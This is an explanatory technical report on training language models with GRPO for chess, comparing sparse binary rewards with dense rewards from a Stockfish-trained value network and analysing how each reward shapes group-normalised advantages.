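# Dense rewards from a value network versus sparse binary rewards in training language models with GRPO

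## The training method, the chess task and the two rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples to copy. The model produces an answer, an evaluator scores it, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now use this method heavily on language models, especially in mathematics and programming, where software can check the final answer. The score in these fields is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

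Some domains offer a finer score. In chess, strong programs can evaluate every legal move in a position, so a trainer can tell a slightly inferior move from a disastrous one. The trainer can reward a language model only for the exact best move (a *sparse* reward) or reward every move according to its quality (a *dense* reward). Researchers have compared the two mainly in chess and Go, and mainly with one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The effect of either reward depends a good deal on how GRPO uses a score, so this section begins with the algorithm.

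### Policy gradients

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Reinforcement learning calls such a thing a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$: the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. For a language model the state is the prompt, and the action is usually the whole answer. Policy gradient methods change the parameters in the direction

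$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes it. The gradient on the right is the direction that makes the sampled answer more probable. $\Psi$ is a number for how good the answer was. A positive $\Psi$ raises the answer's probability, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it alone. Nobody has to show the model a good answer, but the model does have to produce one now and then, because the method only reweights answers that the model itself has sampled.

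Using the raw reward as $\Psi$ works in principle, but the updates are very noisy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no sampled answer is pushed towards a lower probability, and a mediocre answer becomes more likely just because it was sampled. Verma (2026) points out in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that a reward of 0.7 could be a good result on a hard question or a poor one on an easy question. The standard remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected reward on this prompt. The difference is the answer's *advantage*. A baseline $b(s)$ that depends only on the prompt reduces the noise without changing the average update, since the expected value of $b(s)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is zero.

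### GRPO

GRPO is based on an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a second network. This network, called the *critic* or value function, learns alongside the language model and predicts the remaining reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping the critic. It is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it requires extra memory and computation. The reward also usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at all the earlier ones.

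GRPO replaces the critic with an average. For each prompt the training program samples a group of $G$ answers, obtains their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes for answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in the answer receives this same number. Since all answers in a group respond to the same prompt, the prompt's difficulty largely cancels out. Some variants don't divide by the standard deviation.

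The advantages then enter an objective that the program maximises. Token $t$ of answer $i$ contributes the term

$$J_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The program averages these terms over the tokens of each answer, then over the $G$ answers in the group, and finally over prompts. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the answer. The two models differ once the program takes more than one gradient step on the same batch of answers, and clipping limits how far those extra steps can change the model. A token from an above-average answer stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, and a token from a below-average answer stops once its ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. A token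 whose probability has moved in the wrong direction still contributes its full gradient.

The last term discourages the model from drifting. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it at each token as

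$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1,$$

which is zero where the two models agree and positive where they do not. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta = 0.04$ with groups of 64 answers. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, the study that compares the two chess rewards head to head, use a much weaker $\beta = 0.001$, groups of eight and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Many recent training set-ups for reasoning models switch the penalty off altogether.

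The reward appears in this objective only in $A_i$. For the chess study, Hwang and colleagues list a single epoch and equal sampling batch and mini-batch sizes, which implies one gradient step per batch. The ratio then stays at 1, so the clip has almost no effect.

### The chess task

Hwang and colleagues give the model a chess position and a list of every legal move, and ask for the best one. They also instruct it to evaluate the position, compare candidate moves, consider the opponent's likely replies and justify its choice, and briefly remind it how the pieces move. The model writes its reasoning between one pair of tags and a single move between another. The positions come from puzzles on Lichess, a free chess website. Each position in a puzzle's known winning sequence, paired with its solution move, is one training example.

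A position reaches the model in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which packs a board into one line of text. One of the study's own examples reads:

`6k1/1r3p2/4p1p1/3pQ2p/3r3P/8/5PP1/6K1 w - - 2 35`

The slashes separate the eight rows of the board, starting from Black's side. Capital letters stand for White's pieces, small letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. The rest of the string shows that White is to move, neither side can castle and no *en passant* capture is possible, and it ends with two move counters. The model has to reconstruct the board from this string to work out which pieces attack which. White has 26 legal moves in this position, one of which is to take an undefended rook on d4 with the queen on e5.

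Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN), used in chess books, names the piece and its destination, so a queen on e5 capturing on d4 is written Qxd4. The notation of the Universal Chess Interface (UCI), which chess programs use to communicate, gives only the starting and destination squares, so the same move is e5d4. SAN also marks check with a plus sign and checkmate with a hash sign. Hwang and colleagues list the legal moves in SAN, and one of their example prompts contains Qg7#, where the hash sign identifies the winning move. In *VAM*, a later chess study, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) require UCI for this reason.

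The standard judge of moves is Stockfish, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations and evaluates the result. It reports evaluations in centipawns, hundredths of the value of a pawn. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, convert a centipawn score $c$ into a winning chance with a formula from Lichess:

$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

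A level position comes out at 50%, an advantage of one pawn at about 59%, and an advantage of three pawns at about 75%.

Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how many points the stronger one will score. Lichess rates puzzles in a similar way, by how often players solve them, and the test puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues assembled are rated from 399 to 2867. *Puzzle accuracy* is the share of puzzles that a model answers with the reference solution. Ruoss and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues require the whole sequence of moves, whereas Zhang and colleagues count a single move, so their percentages are not directly comparable. For complete games, Zhang and colleagues use *average centipawn loss*. They compare Stockfish's evaluation before and after each of the model's moves, count any drop as the loss, and average over the game, so a lower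 number is better.

### The two rewards

Let $s$ be the position, $a$ the move in the model's answer and $a^*$ the reference move. The sparse reward is

$$r_{\text{sparse}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the dense reward is

$$r_{\text{dense}} = Q_\theta(s,a), \qquad 0 \le Q_\theta(s,a) \le 1.$$

$Q_\theta$ is a *value network*, which Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations to predict the chance of winning after a given move. Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, not the language model's. If the predicted chance is 67%, the answer earns 0.67. In each run, Hwang and colleagues use either this dense reward or the sparse binary one, and always add 0.1 for correct tags and 0.1 for writing in English. No part of the reward directly measures the quality of the reasoning.

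Suppose the reference move in the position above is Qxd4. The quiet move Qg3 keeps the queen but misses the free rook, while the check Qg7+ lets the black king capture the queen. The sparse reward is 0 for both moves, but the dense reward can give them different scores. While an answer key is enough for the sparse reward, the dense reward needs an evaluator that is accurate about bad moves as well as good ones, because a language model new to chess will play many bad moves.

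Hwang and colleagues call $Q_\theta$ their "expert critic", which can be confusing because GRPO removed the critic that PPO uses. PPO's critic learns during the run and estimates the reward this particular language model will get, which helps to set the baseline. The value network is trained beforehand, takes only the position and the move as input, and supplies the reward itself. A baseline that depends only on the prompt can be very inaccurate without changing the direction of the average update, but if the value network rates a move too highly, training pushes the language model towards that move.

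### Two meanings of "dense"

In the earlier, classical usage of reinforcement learning, a reward is dense if it arrives at many time steps and sparse if it arrives rarely, for instance only when a robot reaches its goal. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) follows this usage when it calls human feedback on a model's text sparse, because the score comes at the end of the sequence. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines reward density as the fraction of state transitions whose reward exceeds the base reward.

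GRPO can be dense in that older sense. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a second model scores every reasoning step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that follow. In the chess comparison, however, both rewards give a single number to the whole answer once it is complete, and "dense" means *graded*. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) uses the word in the same way for mathematics, contrasting a reward model's continuous score with a checker's 0 or 1. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) draws a related distinction between rewards that are rare in time and rewards that are close to zero when the learner's result is far from the target.

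The formal definition of density only partly fits the chess task. If each of the 26 legal moves in the example counts as a transition, the sparse reward has a density of 1/26, about 4%, while the dense reward is positive for almost every move. But density doesn't measure how much the rewards differ, and GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group.

After the language model chooses a move, no opponent replies, and the next prompt is another position from the dataset. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this single-step arrangement as a bandit problem, with one prompt, one action and one reward. Although a chess game is long, the value network summarizes the rest of the game in a single number. Exploration therefore has a narrower meaning than usual. Zhang and colleagues observe that the model needs to try different moves in the same position, since a group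 of near-identical answers gives GRPO very little to compare.

### What the evidence has to settle

Partial credit could give a model something to learn from while it still rarely finds the best move, and that benefit might or might not last once it finds the move more often. Partial credit can also mislead training if the evaluator is wrong, or if the model gets most of the available reward from decent moves without learning to find the best one. The reward for a second-best move could be the predicted chance of winning. A trainer could instead count a draw as half a win, or ignore the probabilities and base the reward on the move's rank among the legal moves. The same mistake can reduce the reward by a different amount under each of these rules.

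## How the value network was built and where its scores are wrong

The quality of the dense reward in the main chess study depends on the network that computes it. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built this network to test whether a model could play strong chess without searching through possible continuations. They first released the work in February 2024 as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. Hwang and colleagues later used the largest of the team's three networks, which has about 270 million parameters.

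### The training data

Ruoss and colleagues downloaded 10 million Lichess games, most of them between humans of widely varying strength, and extracted every distinct position, about 530 million. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion scored pairs of position and move. This would have taken about 8,680 days, or nearly 24 years, on a single processor.

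Most legal moves in a chess position are bad, so the scores in this dataset are skewed towards zero and the network trained on many blunders. Stockfish has no score for illegal moves, so training never corrected the network's output for them. When the researchers had an action-value network of this kind score all 1,968 moves that can occur in chess, the highest-scoring move was legal in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions. A trainer therefore has to check legality separately before using the score.

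Ruoss and colleagues used the same data for a supervised learning comparison that resembles the one between dense and sparse rewards. They trained three small networks on 40 million examples each: one to predict the scores of moves, one to predict the scores of positions, and one to imitate Stockfish's best move. In a tournament among the three, both score predictors finished about 250 Elo points above the imitator. The researchers suspect that best-move labels contain less information because they leave out Stockfish's evaluations of the other moves. Even so, the imitator was given the best move in every example, whereas a model trained with GRPO first has to find it.

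### From centipawns to a predicted value

The labels are Stockfish's centipawn evaluations, converted to win percentages with the Lichess formula, whose curve is steep around zero and flat at both ends. A mistake of 300 centipawns lowers the win percentage from 50% to about 25% in a level position, but only from 97.5% to 92.9% for a player who is ahead by 1,000 centipawns. Lichess adopted the formula because losing three pawns' worth of advantage hardly affects the result of a game that is already won.

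The reward that Hwang and colleagues describe as a win probability is closer to an expected score, in which a draw counts as half a win. The formula's values for $c$ and $-c$ centipawns always add up to 100%, so if they were win probabilities, draws would have zero probability. Yet the formula gives a level position 50%, and according to Stockfish's documentation, an evaluation of zero between equally strong engines means a draw nearly every time. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, an analysis published on Lichess, also treats the formula as an expected score.

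The expected score from a given advantage also depends on how strong the players are. Lichess uses games among players rated 2300 as its benchmark, and the grandmaster analysis, which covers about 4,500 recent games, found that the Lichess curve reflects players weaker than grandmasters. On Stockfish's own scale, which its developers calibrated on games between copies of the engine, an advantage of one pawn means a 50% chance of winning. If nearly all the other games end in draws, the expected score is about 75%, compared with 59% on the Lichess curve. Switching curves would not change how the moves rank, but the same mistake would reduce the reward by a different amount.

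The network reads the position as a string of 77 characters, followed by a single token for the move, and passes them through 16 transformer layers. Its output is a probability for each of 128 equal bins between 0% and 100%, each about 0.8 percentage points wide. The score of the move is the average over the bins,

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{128} p_i(s,a)\,z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the value of bin $i$ and $p_i$ the probability that the network assigns to it.

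Ordinary classification would treat one bin as correct and all the others as equally wrong, even though missing by one bin is a much smaller error than missing by fifty. The HL-Gauss loss, which Hwang and colleagues name as the network's training loss, spreads the target over neighbouring bins. If Stockfish's value is $q$ and bin $i$ runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the target for that bin and the loss are

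$$y_i=\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_i-q}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{l_i-q}{\sigma}\right),\qquad L=-\sum_{i=1}^{128} y_i\log p_i.$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Near 0% and 100%, the targets need rescaling so that they add up to one. Ruoss and colleagues define $\sigma$ as 0.75 divided by the number of bins, which is three quarters of a bin's width. They also print a value of about 0.05, which doesn't fit 128 bins. With the defined $\sigma$, a value in the middle of a bin has about half of its target on that bin and 23% on each neighbour.

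### How strong the network is

The network solves 95.4% of the test puzzles, counting only complete solutions. Puzzles are a favourable test because one move usually stands out, whereas a dense reward also depends on the network's scores for the other moves. In ordinary positions, according to the first version of the paper, the 270-million-parameter network chose Stockfish's best move 69.4% of the time. The paper also compares how the network and Stockfish rank all the legal moves, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The result was 0.300, which, without ties, would mean the two agree on the order of about 65% of all pairs of moves.

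Some of this disagreement is harmless, since many moves are almost equally good and many others lose equally badly. But the network is much less reliable at ranking all the moves than its puzzle accuracy suggests, and a rank reward computed from its scores would have the same problem.

Two Elo ratings are in circulation for the same network. Hwang and colleagues cite 2299, which comes from 228 Lichess games, nearly all against other chess programs. The higher figure, 2895, comes from 174 games against humans only. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap:

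- Humans tend to resign lost positions, while many programs play on and give the network more chances to spoil a win.
- Humans and programs on Lichess rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more severely than humans do.

Only the tactical mistakes are clearly errors in the scores themselves, because each is a move that the network rated above every alternative. The researchers recruited chess masters to review the games, and in most of the losses to chess programs, a single tactical blunder explained the result. In another game, the network rated a rook capture highest and Black's position as better, while Stockfish rated White's as better. The masters agreed with Stockfish, and by the next move the network also rated White's position as better. The network re-evaluates the position at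 every move during a game, but a GRPO reward for a single move uses only the first evaluation.

### Won positions, forced mates and repetitions

The top bin begins at about 99.2%, which corresponds to an advantage of roughly 1,316 centipawns. Every move that leaves a larger advantage gets the same label, and hopeless positions likewise share the bottom bin. Stockfish reports a forced mate as a number of moves instead of a centipawn score, and Ruoss and colleagues convert all forced mates to 100%, so these go into the top bin too. In one of their examples, the smallest network, with 9 million parameters, could have forced mate in three with a knight check but chose a different check that took five. A network of this kind doesn't carry a plan from one move to the next, so it can switch between winning continuations until it spoils the win.

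The network's outputs for two such moves may still differ by a fraction of a percentage point. Nothing in the labels accounts for that difference, but in a group of only winning moves, GRPO would have little else to compare.

This should happen less often with puzzles than in complete games, because Lichess uses winning chances to screen out puzzles with several winning solutions. Go has a similar problem. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) used win rates from KataGo, a leading Go program, to train a language model, and 45.2% of those win rates were below 1% or above 99%. When building their test positions, they used KataGo's estimate of the final points margin instead of win rates to verify which of two moves was better.

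The network also has no information about how a position arose. A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, but FEN doesn't record earlier positions, so the network may give a high score to a move that throws away the win by repetition. For its games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues added two safeguards. If a move would trigger the repetition rule, they set its value to 50%. If the network rated its top five moves above 99%, they checked those moves with Stockfish and, if its evaluations agreed, played the one Stockfish ranked highest. Both Elo ratings therefore measure the network with these safeguards, which the reward used by Hwang and colleagues doesn't have. Repetition matters little in isolated puzzles, but it would affect a reward for whole games.

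### Positions unlike the training data

All the training positions came from ordinary chess games. Ruoss and colleagues measured a rating of 2054 for their smallest network in standard chess and 1539 in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each player's back row at the start. They didn't report a Chess960 rating for the 270-million-parameter network.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of that larger size on the same collection of positions to predict Stockfish's best move. They first removed about 2.5 million positions that can only arise after a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. The network matched Stockfish's first choice in 56% of familiar test positions and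 about 30% of unfamiliar ones. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights it did so only 2% of the time, although 90% of its moves were still legal. In puzzles, the same unfamiliar features lowered its accuracy on the next move only from 70.5% to 67.7%.

These results are indirect evidence about the value network, since this model chooses moves and doesn't score them. A move that differs from Stockfish's isn't always a mistake, because many moves probably win on a board with 15 extra knights. But the results show that a network can still play legal moves in a strange position while its choice of moves gets much worse, and a trainer who checks only legality would miss this.

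Even very strong evaluators have such gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that lose to amateurs but regularly beat KataGo by leading it into positions where it blunders.

The puzzles in the main chess study and the network's training data both come from Lichess games, so most of the puzzle positions should be familiar to the network. The risk of wrong scores would be greater if a weak language model played its own games and reached positions that human players seldom reach.

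### Using Stockfish directly

The network approximates Stockfish, so a trainer could also query Stockfish itself. With 50 milliseconds for each legal move, Stockfish solves 99.1% of the puzzles and reaches a rating of 2713 against programs on Lichess, about 400 points above the network. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) lists Stockfish at 3652 and the network at 2895, but this exaggerates the gap because the first number comes from a rating list for computer programs and the second from blitz games against humans.

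Stockfish also reports the length of a forced mate, which the network does not, and can give separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, which the network also lacks and which Zhang and colleagues use to compute their rewards. Stockfish makes mistakes too. It discards most continuations early so that it can search deeply, and according to its documentation, it can therefore miss short mates that a full search would find. It is also worse at choosing the best move when it analyses several moves in one search.

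The network is much faster than Stockfish. On average it took 57 milliseconds to choose a move on a specialised AI chip, while Stockfish, at 50 milliseconds per legal move, took 1,525. Stockfish also runs only on ordinary processors, where it can compete with other parts of the training program for computing time. *ChessArena* (2025), which rewards a language model for choosing one of Stockfish's top moves, avoids this by computing those moves before training starts. Hwang and colleagues could have done the same. Their dataset has 19,200 positions with about 30 legal moves each, so scoring every move at 50 milliseconds would take around eight hours on one processor core. The network's speed is a bigger advantage when training keeps producing new positions.

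The value network's scores are easier to repeat than Stockfish's. Given the same position and move, the network returns the same score apart from rounding. Stockfish's output can vary when it uses several threads, or when its search is limited by time, because it searches less on a busy machine. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), another chess study that uses Stockfish as the reward, therefore runs it on one thread to a depth of 12 half-moves. Even these settings may not be enough. In *Stockfish randomicity* (2023), a discussion among chess programmers, one participant points out that a single-threaded search can still return different moves if the size of its memory table changes. A user in another discussion, *stockfish different evaluation values*, got identical output on one thread only after restarting the engine, apparently because it reuses stored results. *The Weight of Silence* keeps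 a single engine process running throughout training, so earlier queries could influence later scores.

The value network's training labels have a related flaw. Ruoss and colleagues didn't clear Stockfish's stored results between the legal moves of a position, so the moves Stockfish considered first got less accurate evaluations than later ones. Longer searches made little difference and brought no steady improvement. Small networks trained on labels from searches of 50, 100, 200 and 500 milliseconds per move had puzzle accuracies between 83.3% and 85.4%.

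## What each reward does inside a GRPO update

GRPO's advantage formula uses the rewards in a group of answers to determine which answers an update reinforces and how strongly. Much of the difference between sparse and dense rewards can therefore be calculated without a training run.

### How often a sparse reward produces an update

Suppose the model finds the reference move in a position with probability $p$. A group of $G$ independent answers misses it every time with probability $(1-p)^G$ and finds it every time with probability $p^G$. In both cases all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero. (Training programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The probability that the group carries any signal is

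$$P_{\text{signal}} = 1-(1-p)^G-p^G.$$

Zhang and colleagues provide realistic values of $p$. To build a dataset for supervised fine-tuning, they sampled eight answers for each of 100,000 positions from two general-purpose models, before any chess training. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave the reference move in 5.7% of its answers, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 8.9%. With groups of eight, the formula gives about 38% and 53%. The match rates at the start of a GRPO run may differ somewhat, because they used a sampling temperature of 0.6 for this dataset and 1.0 for GRPO, and a lower temperature makes a model's answers less varied.

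These percentages are upper limits for the given match rates, because they assume that all positions are equally hard. The formula is concave in $p$, because one solution is enough to make a group informative and further solutions to the same position add nothing to the count. Any spread in difficulty therefore lowers the average. If the 3B model had no chance in half the positions and an 11.5% chance in the rest, its overall match rate would still be 5.7%, but only 31% of groups would carry a signal. If it could solve only one position in ten, with a 57% chance each time, about 10% of groups would.

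Silent groups are common in mathematics too. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. In some of those groups, every answer is right.

At the match rates in chess, most informative groups contain exactly one solution. Its advantage is $\sqrt{7}\approx 2.65$, while each of the seven misses gets about −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect. Larger groups would include a success more often, but the 3B model would need about 40 answers per position for 90% of groups to be informative, even if all positions were equally hard. Bay and Yearick also calculate that, for a problem the model solves 5% of the time, the average update from a group of eight is only 54% as large as that from a very large group. Reaching 95% takes 69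 answers for such a problem, but only 11 for one the model solves half the time.

Another remedy is to keep sampling. *GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write formal proofs. When every proof in a group fails, it samples again until one succeeds or it reaches a limit. With a 5.7% success rate, a model needs about 17 answers on average to get its first solution, and extra sampling doesn't help with a position that the model cannot solve.

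The dense reward produces an update whenever a group contains two moves with different scores. If every move has a different score, a group produces no update only when all $G$ samples are the same move. This happens with probability $\sum_a \pi(a)^G$, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the model plays move $a$. The probability is tiny for a model that spreads its choices over many moves. But if a model plays the same wrong move 90% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight contain only that move, and neither reward produces an update from those groups.

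### A group that misses the solution

In this example, a position's solution is worth 0.95, and all eight answers in the group miss it. Their scores are 0.50, 0.48, 0.45, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.02, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.182. The table shows the resulting advantages, leaving out format rewards. The last two columns are for a second group, in which the solution replaces the worst move.

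| Score of the move | Solution missed: sparse | Solution missed: dense | Solution found: sparse | Solution found: dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (solution) | – | – | +2.65 | +2.14 |
| 0.50 | 0 | +1.37 | −0.38 | +0.49 |
| 0.48 | 0 | +1.26 | −0.38 | +0.42 |
| 0.45 | 0 | +1.10 | −0.38 | +0.31 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.38 | −0.61 |
| 0.15 | 0 | −0.55 | −0.38 | −0.79 |
| 0.10 (two answers) | 0 | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.98 |
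| 0.02 | 0 | −1.26 | – | – |

In the first group, the sparse reward is zero for all eight moves. The dense reward makes the three playable moves more likely and the five bad ones less likely, which helps a model that still blunders most of the time.

In the same example, the dense reward also reinforces a bad move. The move worth 0.50 turns a winning position into a level one, but it gets an advantage of +1.37 because GRPO compares it only with the other seven answers. The advantage would be the same if the missed solution were worth 0.55 instead of 0.95. In the second group, which contains the solution, the dense reward still reinforces the 0.50 move, while the sparse reward suppresses it.

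A simplified model shows where this can lead. Suppose the language model had a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each move, and a softmax function turned these numbers into probabilities. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so an update leaves the logit of an unsampled move exactly where it was. The solution's probability then falls if the reinforced moves were already more probable than the suppressed ones. Averaged over all possible groups, and without the division by the standard deviation, the logit of move $a$ changes at a rate proportional to

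$$\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the model's average reward in this position. If the model plays the solution 2% of the time and the 0.50 move 30% of the time, and its average reward is 0.25, the rates are $0.02\times0.70=0.014$ and $0.30\times0.25=0.075$. The mediocre move gains about five times as fast.

The push towards the mediocre move disappears as the average reward approaches 0.50, and the solution is then the only move with a reward well above average. But by then the model may play the solution so rarely that most groups don't contain it, which is also the problem with the sparse reward. A real language model has no separate logit for each move. Its parameters affect many positions at once, so training on other positions could make the solution more or less likely in this one.

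### Won positions and the standard deviation

In a position that is already won, four answers might score 0.99 and four 0.98. On the Lichess curve, both scores correspond to a lead of more than ten pawns, and the gap between them is only slightly wider than one of the value network's 128 bins. The mean is 0.985 and the standard deviation 0.005, so the GRPO advantages are +1 and −1. A group with four correct and four incorrect answers gets the same advantages under the sparse reward.

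The cause is the division by the standard deviation. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticised this division for a related reason. It gives extra weight to questions whose rewards vary little, such as those the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. Other reinforcement learning methods often normalise advantages too, but usually across a whole batch, which doesn't change the weight of one question relative to another. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also stops dividing each answer's contribution by its length, because doing so penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones.

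Liu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on competition mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a binary reward. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers and maintained accuracy. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once and removing the division by length would be expected to shorten wrong answers. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changes the terms one at a time, on grade-school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs there, against 52.6% for standard GRPO, and its average gain was smaller than the difference between its two runs.

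For binary rewards, a small effect is what the algebra suggests. Bay and Yearick prove that if $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the update for that prompt is

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Here $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by $\sigma$, so its factor is $\sigma^2$. For a given difference between $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$, an evenly split group produces the largest update under both rules, but the division narrows the gap between it and other groups. A group of eight with one correct answer has 66% of the weight of an even split under standard GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO. The division therefore gives hard problems relatively more weight. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 artificial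 prompts, standard GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts, where Dr. GRPO stalled. The division probably helps with a sparse chess reward, because an informative group typically contains only one success.

Dividing by the standard deviation can have a much larger effect with dense rewards. In an informative group of eight binary rewards, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division multiplies differences in reward by a factor between two and three. The standard deviation of dense rewards has no such lower limit. The factor is about 5.5 in the group that misses the solution and 200 in the won position.

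*GradAlign* (2026) shows that the division can also change the direction of learning, using an example with three equally likely actions worth 0, 1 and 3. The average reward is 4/3, so the ordinary policy gradient makes the middle action less likely. But in groups of two, the better action always gets +1 and the worse one −1, regardless of the gap between them. The middle action is better than one alternative and worse than the other, so on average its logit doesn't change. Larger groups retain some information about the size of the gaps within a group, but the division still removes the overall scale.

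Whether this is harmful depends on how reliable small gaps between rewards are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as the answer's true quality plus noise. Dividing by the standard deviation helps when the differences are real, but does harm when the rewards are noisy and close together, because it amplifies the noise. Leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers in experiments with a learned reward model, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. The value network repeats its errors every time it sees the same position and move, so they aren't random noise, but among winning moves they can easily be as large as the gaps between the scores.

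*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) replaces the division with a fixed multiplier, so the advantage is six times the difference from the group's mean. It uses a method related to GRPO, with graded scores for writing and instruction-following. The paper's stated reason for the change is that rescaling is unstable in low-variance groups. In the two chess groups, this rule would give the 0.50 move an advantage of +1.5, close to its value under standard GRPO, while the winning moves would get only +0.03 and −0.03.

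### Format rewards when every move is wrong

When no answer in a group has the right move, the sparse rewards in the chess study can differ only by the format bonuses, which are 0.1 for tags and 0.1 for English, compared with 1 for the right move. Suppose six of eight wrong answers earn a bonus of 0.1 and two earn none. The mean is 0.075 and the standard deviation 0.043, so the six get an advantage of +0.58 and the two get −1.73. These advantages depend only on format, but every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so the update also reinforces six wrong moves and the reasoning that led to them.

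Making the bonus smaller doesn't help. If a bonus of size $\lambda$ is the only difference between the answers' rewards, both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation are proportional to $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. A bonus of 0.001 produces practically the same update as one of 0.1.

The effect should fade once all the answers earn the bonuses, because a bonus that every answer gets doesn't change the advantages. Until then, the reinforcement of wrong moves is mostly noise that averages out over many positions, unless some moves tend to accompany good formatting. This reasoning is derived from the formula and doesn't establish that format rewards caused any particular result in the chess experiments.

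Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, measured a severe version of the effect outside chess. Language models carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a sparse reward for success and a small extra reward based on how well they predicted the next observation. In groups where every attempt failed, dividing by the standard deviation scaled this extra reward up to full size. The models became very good at prediction, but their success rate fell to 1% or less whether the extra reward's coefficient was 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. When Wang removed only the division, success returned to the level of runs without the extra reward.

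Format bonuses are probably less dangerous than the prediction reward. Wang's baseline runs included a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions under the same normalisation, and none of them collapsed. A model can soon learn to follow a format rule every time, and then all its responses get the same format reward, whereas the prediction reward kept varying as long as the model visited new situations. Wang's program also normalised over a pool of up to 200 individual steps, which allows far larger advantages than a group of eight.

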